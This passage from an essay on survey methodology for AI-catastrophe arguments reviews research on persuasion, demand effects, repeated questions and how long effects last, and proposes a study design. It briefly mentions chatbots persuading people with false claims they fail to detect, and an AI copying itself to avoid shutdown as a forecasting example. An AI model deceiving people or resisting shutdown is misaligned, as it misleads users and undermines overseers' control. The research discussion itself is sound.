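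Accuracy seems to have made hardly any difference in these conversations. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to suspect the partner of lying or making things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### The same text in a more prominent place

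Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI-written summary emphasizing benefits, some had one emphasizing harms, and some had none. The summary appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page.

Both kinds of summary moved attitudes toward their own side by almost the same amount, 0.25 standard deviations for benefits and 0.27 for harms. Summaries moved attitudes further when they were at the top than when they were in the middle, by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms. These two differences were statistically significant together, but the one for benefits was not significant by itself. Position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

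If Xu and colleagues put equal numbers of summaries in each place, moving the text to the top made it roughly one and a half to two times as persuasive. The reasons in a summary are equally good wherever it appears, so this is an effect of presentation. People may still have responded to the reasons, because more of them may have read the summary when it came first. They may also have taken its position as a sign that the search engine had ranked it as important, or relied too heavily on whatever they saw first. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to make sure that everyone read the summary, wherever it appeared.

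Paid participants are more attentive than most people searching online. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. If so, where an argument appears could matter more outside experiments than small differences in its quality.

### What readers might notice in a catastrophe argument

The exam experiment suggests that readers distinguish strong arguments from weak ones more when the subject seems to affect them. Students who might have to take the exam were unmoved by arguments such as an anecdote about a friend's career, which is almost irrelevant to whether a university should have an exam. Few voters name AI among their most important issues, so most people who read about AI catastrophe in a survey may be more like the students for whom the exam was ten years away. That would make it less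 surprising that, in the AI Impacts poll, an argument about music did not do obviously worse than real arguments for catastrophe.

But the argument from expert opinion did worst in that poll, even though readers with little at stake would also be expected to rely heavily on experts. The low figure in the argument may explain this, or people may distrust those giving the warnings, as the conservatives Engagious studied perhaps distrusted AI executives.

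The number of arguments could also have affected the AI Impacts poll. In the first round, people who read about competent agents saw one argument followed by several objections, so anyone who only counted points would have sided with the objections. This could help explain why p(doom) fell, even if the rebuttals were no better than the argument and people weren't just following whatever came last. An inexpensive test would be to give each argument as many supporting points as objections.

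Readers' inability to detect falsehoods may matter less here than it does for conspiracy theories. In the conspiracy experiments, truth helped mainly by limiting what an honest chatbot could say. The argument about competent agents consists mostly of predictions that can't be fact-checked, so a rule against false statements would leave most of it and most of its rebuttal unchanged. The rule would restrict arguments that rely on events, such as the Hugging Face break-in, where a writer on either side can get the facts wrong.

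Readers of catastrophe arguments can therefore go only by how strong an argument seems, and it is unclear how well they judge that when the question is how probable something is. Petty and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could test the argument about competent agents with and without its competence step, asking half of the readers about the next ten years and half about the next two centuries. If people examine arguments more closely when they expect to be affected, leaving out that step should weaken the argument more for those asked about the next ten years.

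## Tests of whether belief changed or only the survey answer

Even if readers can judge how strong a catastrophe argument seems, their survey answers may not reflect that judgment. Someone who has just read an essay about human extinction can easily tell which side it takes. If the next question asks for their p(doom), they may follow the essay's direction and raise their answer from 10% to 15% to be helpful, without believing the danger is any greater. Researchers call this a demand effect.

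The AI Impacts poll made it easy for respondents to guess at what the researchers wanted, because Grace and Young labeled every text as an argument for danger. But most people who changed their answers in the first round lowered them, so they can't simply have followed the label. They may instead have guessed from the attached counterarguments that the researchers wanted lower answers.

### Telling people what the researcher expects

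If people help researchers whenever they can guess the hypothesis, telling them the hypothesis should make an experiment's effect larger. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested this by repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions stressed the group's right to free speech. In another, participants considered whether the United States should attack a country developing nuclear weapons, and the country was a democracy in only some versions.

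Mummolo and Peterson told some participants nothing about the purpose of the experiment and gave others a hint or stated the hypothesis outright. In two of the experiments, they told some participants that the researchers expected one result and told others the opposite, with a plausible reason each time.

When they weren't told the hypothesis, 33% of participants picked the right one from a list of six or seven. Stating it plainly raised that share by 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and by 19 points in an experiment about choosing news stories. But participants who had read the hypothesis were no more likely to give answers that confirmed it, whichever result the researchers said they expected.

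Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect of calling the country a democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect of describing a welfare recipient as lazy by about 5 points, though the second increase was borderline significant. The bonus made no detectable difference in two samples from the survey company Qualtrics. Some people can evidently give the answers a researcher wants, but they don't seem to do so without a bonus.

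A small demand effect could still have gone unnoticed. Mummolo and Peterson looked for one among people who, without being told, had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. The next experiment moved these people six points more on a 100-point scale than it moved the others, though chance could explain the difference. If the whole difference was a demand effect, it would have inflated the average result by two to three points, from about 18 to 21. In a larger comparison that included people who had read the hypothesis, the difference was one point, which would imply inflation of less than a point.

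Even in the worst case, demand effects could not explain all of Coppock's typical five-point effect, but they could explain the entire 1.3-point rise in the AI Impacts poll. Mummolo and Peterson make an exception for studies of very small effects. Their results are also less reassuring about the Harvard event, where the rise was more than six points, because they studied online surveys, in which nobody meets the researcher. They note that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from cues that researchers give in person. The Harvard audience answered anonymously, but had just spent an hour with the two people running the study.

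Many participants couldn't identify the hypothesis even after reading it, which Mummolo and Peterson take as a sign of inattention. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) relays a similar explanation from a researcher named Sood. People who don't take in a one-sentence hypothesis can't adjust their answers to fit it, but they may not have taken in the argument either. If only half of a treatment group reads a text properly and the group moves five points on average, those readers could have moved ten points.

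### Asking openly for a higher or lower answer

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) deliberately pressured participants to answer a certain way and measured how much their answers changed. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a catastrophe argument raises p(doom). The researcher openly asks some people to give a higher answer than they otherwise would, asks others to give a lower one, and asks the rest for neither. The averages below are invented.

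| Group | Request for a lower answer | No request | Request for a higher answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 23% | 24% | 26% |
| Read the argument | 28% | 29% | 31% |

Without any request, the argument seems to raise p(doom) by five points. If unspoken pressure is no stronger than an open request, the true average p(doom) is between 23% and 26% for people who read nothing, and between 28% and 31% for people who read the argument. The argument's real effect is therefore between two points (28 minus 26) and eight points (31 minus 23).

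De Quidt and colleagues used this approach in seven experiments with eleven standard economic games and about 19,000 participants. Mummolo and Peterson report that the demand effects were modest. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that their potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

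It is less clear that this applies to p(doom). In a game with real money, players can lose money by pleasing the experimenter, whereas survey respondents lose nothing by typing 15% instead of 10%. Answers about AI may also be unusually easy to influence, since even the answer format changed people's estimates in the AI Impacts poll. Mummolo and Peterson's results are the better guide because their participants mostly had no money at stake either, but none of their five experiments asked for the probability of an event.

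People also give answers they don't believe for reasons unrelated to the researcher. Mummolo and Peterson cite a 2015 study by John Bullock and colleagues, in which small bonuses halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Some of the answers given without bonuses had probably expressed party loyalty rather than belief. Researchers can't pay people for accurate p(doom) answers, because nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. They could pay for accurate forecasts of nearer events, such as whether an evaluator will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

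### Asking the same question before and after

Asking for p(doom) twice could distort people's answers in opposite ways. They may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real change in belief. Or they may guess from the repetition what the researcher is testing and change their answer to please the researcher.

In six studies, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021, *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*) found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once, but with much more precision. In a larger replication, Jordan and colleagues found that asking twice made effects about 20% smaller on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%), with smaller effects in 16 of 18 comparisons. If asking twice had mainly made people eager to give the answers they thought researchers wanted, the effects should have grown.

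However, three of Jordan and colleagues' six experiments varied only the wording of a question. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found the opposite in two experiments: asking repeatedly made the effects larger. They think repeated questions give people a chance to revise their opinions. Policy arguments are closer to catastrophe arguments than changes in question wording are, so we can't assume that before-and-after polls on AI understate how far people moved.

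Jordan and colleagues also asked people whether their views had changed since the first question. Among those whose answers had changed, 39% described the change correctly, 50% said their views were about the same, and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. Someone who raised an answer to please a researcher would probably remember doing so, although they might not admit it, so most of the changes don't look deliberate. Some were probably random, like the small movements on the slider in the AI Impacts poll.

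The reduction in effects came almost entirely from people who accurately described their change, or lack of change. This suggests that people who remembered their first answer tried to stick to it. Jordan and colleagues caution that the messages influenced who was accurate, so this evidence is tentative.

### How much of the effect lasts

A wish to please the researcher should matter much less once people no longer have the text in front of them. Coppock reports that a third to a half of an average effect remains after ten days. In the only one of these studies with a follow-up at 30 days, the effect had not declined further since day ten.

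The flat-tax op-ed's effect lasted longer than most, at least online. Ten days later, 80% of it remained among online Republicans and 58% among online Democrats, but less than half among policy professionals. The op-ed had initially moved online Republicans about twice as far as online Democrats, so the remaining effect was nearly three times as large for Republicans (0.9 points against 0.3). That ratio is very uncertain, but it shows that effects can become less similar across groups over time if one group forgets faster.

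Some chatbot effects last much longer. In the 2026 experiments that compared an AI with expert debaters, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If persuasion kept halving every ten days, less than a ten-thousandth would be left after five months. The decline must therefore slow down, as Coppock's 30-day result also suggests. Perhaps part of the initial shift in people's answers comes from a passing mood or a wish to oblige, and the rest is a real change in belief. But ordinary forgetting could produce the same curve, because people tend to forget quickly at first and then more slowly.

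The effects of a message don't always last. The speeches on AI and jobs, for example, had no detectable effect on policy views a couple of months later. Grace and Young asked for p(doom) twice within one survey, so their poll can't show whether anyone still had a higher estimate a week later.

An effect that lasts ten days is good evidence that readers weren't just complying in the moment, though they may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment by James Druckman and Thomas Leeper, who saved a key question for their final survey because they feared that asking it earlier would pressure people to keep their opinions stable. Researchers studying AI arguments could likewise wait until the follow-up to ask some readers for their p(doom).

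A lasting effect doesn't show that readers weighed the argument. A reader might forget every premise of the argument about competent agents and remember only that serious people are afraid of AI. That impression could last for months, and a bad argument might have created it just as easily. To learn whether content mattered, researchers would have to compare how much of the effect remains after a good argument and after a flawed one. A short-lived effect also doesn't show that people were only complying. They may have believed the argument for a week, then forgotten the reasons or heard a convincing reply.

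### Did readers believe the text?

In the discussion that Coppock and colleagues published, Diana Mutz said it was her "pet peeve" that most survey experiments never check whether the treatment worked. She thought the right check for a persuasive message was whether people believed the information, regardless of whether it changed their opinions. She was criticizing survey experiments in general, not Coppock's in particular.

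Druckman thought that whether to include people who barely read the text depended on what the researcher wants to know. Someone studying what happens when a newspaper publishes an op-ed can include them, since many real readers barely read op-eds. Someone studying how people use information needs to know that participants took it in. Whether readers respond to what an argument says is a question of the second kind.

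In their experiments on AI messages, Battiston and colleagues and Brodeur and colleagues checked only whether people understood what they had read, which is less than Mutz wants. Someone can understand the claim that developers will build highly competent AI systems and still think it false.

Asking readers about each premise as well as p(doom) would help show why their answers changed. If p(doom) rises but belief in the premises doesn't, something other than the stated reasoning probably changed the answer. If belief in a premise rises but p(doom) doesn't, either readers accepted the premise but didn't think it made catastrophe more likely, or the change in p(doom) was too small to detect. Researchers should compare these beliefs between randomly assigned groups, not between readers who believed the text and readers who didn't, because the believers may have been more worried before they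 read it.

### A follow-up study of an argument and its rebuttal

A study of the argument about competent agents could combine all these checks. Each person would read one of the following, chosen at random:

- the full argument
- the argument without its step about competence
- the rebuttal alone
- the argument followed by the rebuttal
- a text about AI and music, with the same heading as the argument

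Before participants read the texts, the researchers would tell some that they expect readers to become more worried, tell others that they expect readers to become less worried, and tell the rest nothing. After reading, half of the participants would give their p(doom) and a probability for each premise. The other half would answer these questions only ten days later, in a survey that doesn't mention the texts.

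| Possible result | Answering to please | Lasting lean toward the text's side | Weighing the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers follow what the researchers say they expect | Yes | No | No |
| People first asked after ten days still show an effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| The full argument has more effect than the version without competence | No | No | Yes |
| The full argument raises belief in the competence premise most | No | No | Yes |

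People may do some of all three, so the sizes of these differences would matter more than whether each one appears.

It would be cheaper to give everyone both texts, with half reading the argument first and half the rebuttal first, and to ask for p(doom) after each. But the first text may still influence the second answer, which Liu and Zhang (2026) call carryover in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. They show that if the average carryover depends on which text came first, combining the two rounds gives the true difference between the texts plus half the gap in carryover.

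For example, suppose that after one text, people who read the argument give a p(doom) six points higher on average than people who read the rebuttal. Each group then reads the other text. The argument still adds two points to the answers of people who read it first, but the rebuttal has no lasting effect on those who started with it. The difference in the second round is therefore only four points, and the average across both rounds is five instead of six.

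Unequal carryover is likely here, because a rebuttal makes more sense to someone who has just read the argument. The usual statistical test can easily miss it, as it did when Liu and Zhang added an artificial gap to real data. They still recommend giving people both treatments when there is good reason to expect equal carryover, and point out that the first round is a valid experiment by itself. Researchers should rely on the first round to measure the separate effects of a catastrophe argument and its rebuttal.

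The follow-up would need a very large sample. Jordan and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people when researchers ask only once. If an argument's effect starts at 0.1 standard deviations and halves within ten days, comparing it with a single control text would take about 16,000 people. Asking everyone for their p(doom) a few weeks beforehand could reduce this to between 3,200 and 9,600. With that question placed among many unrelated ones, few people would remember the exact number they had given.
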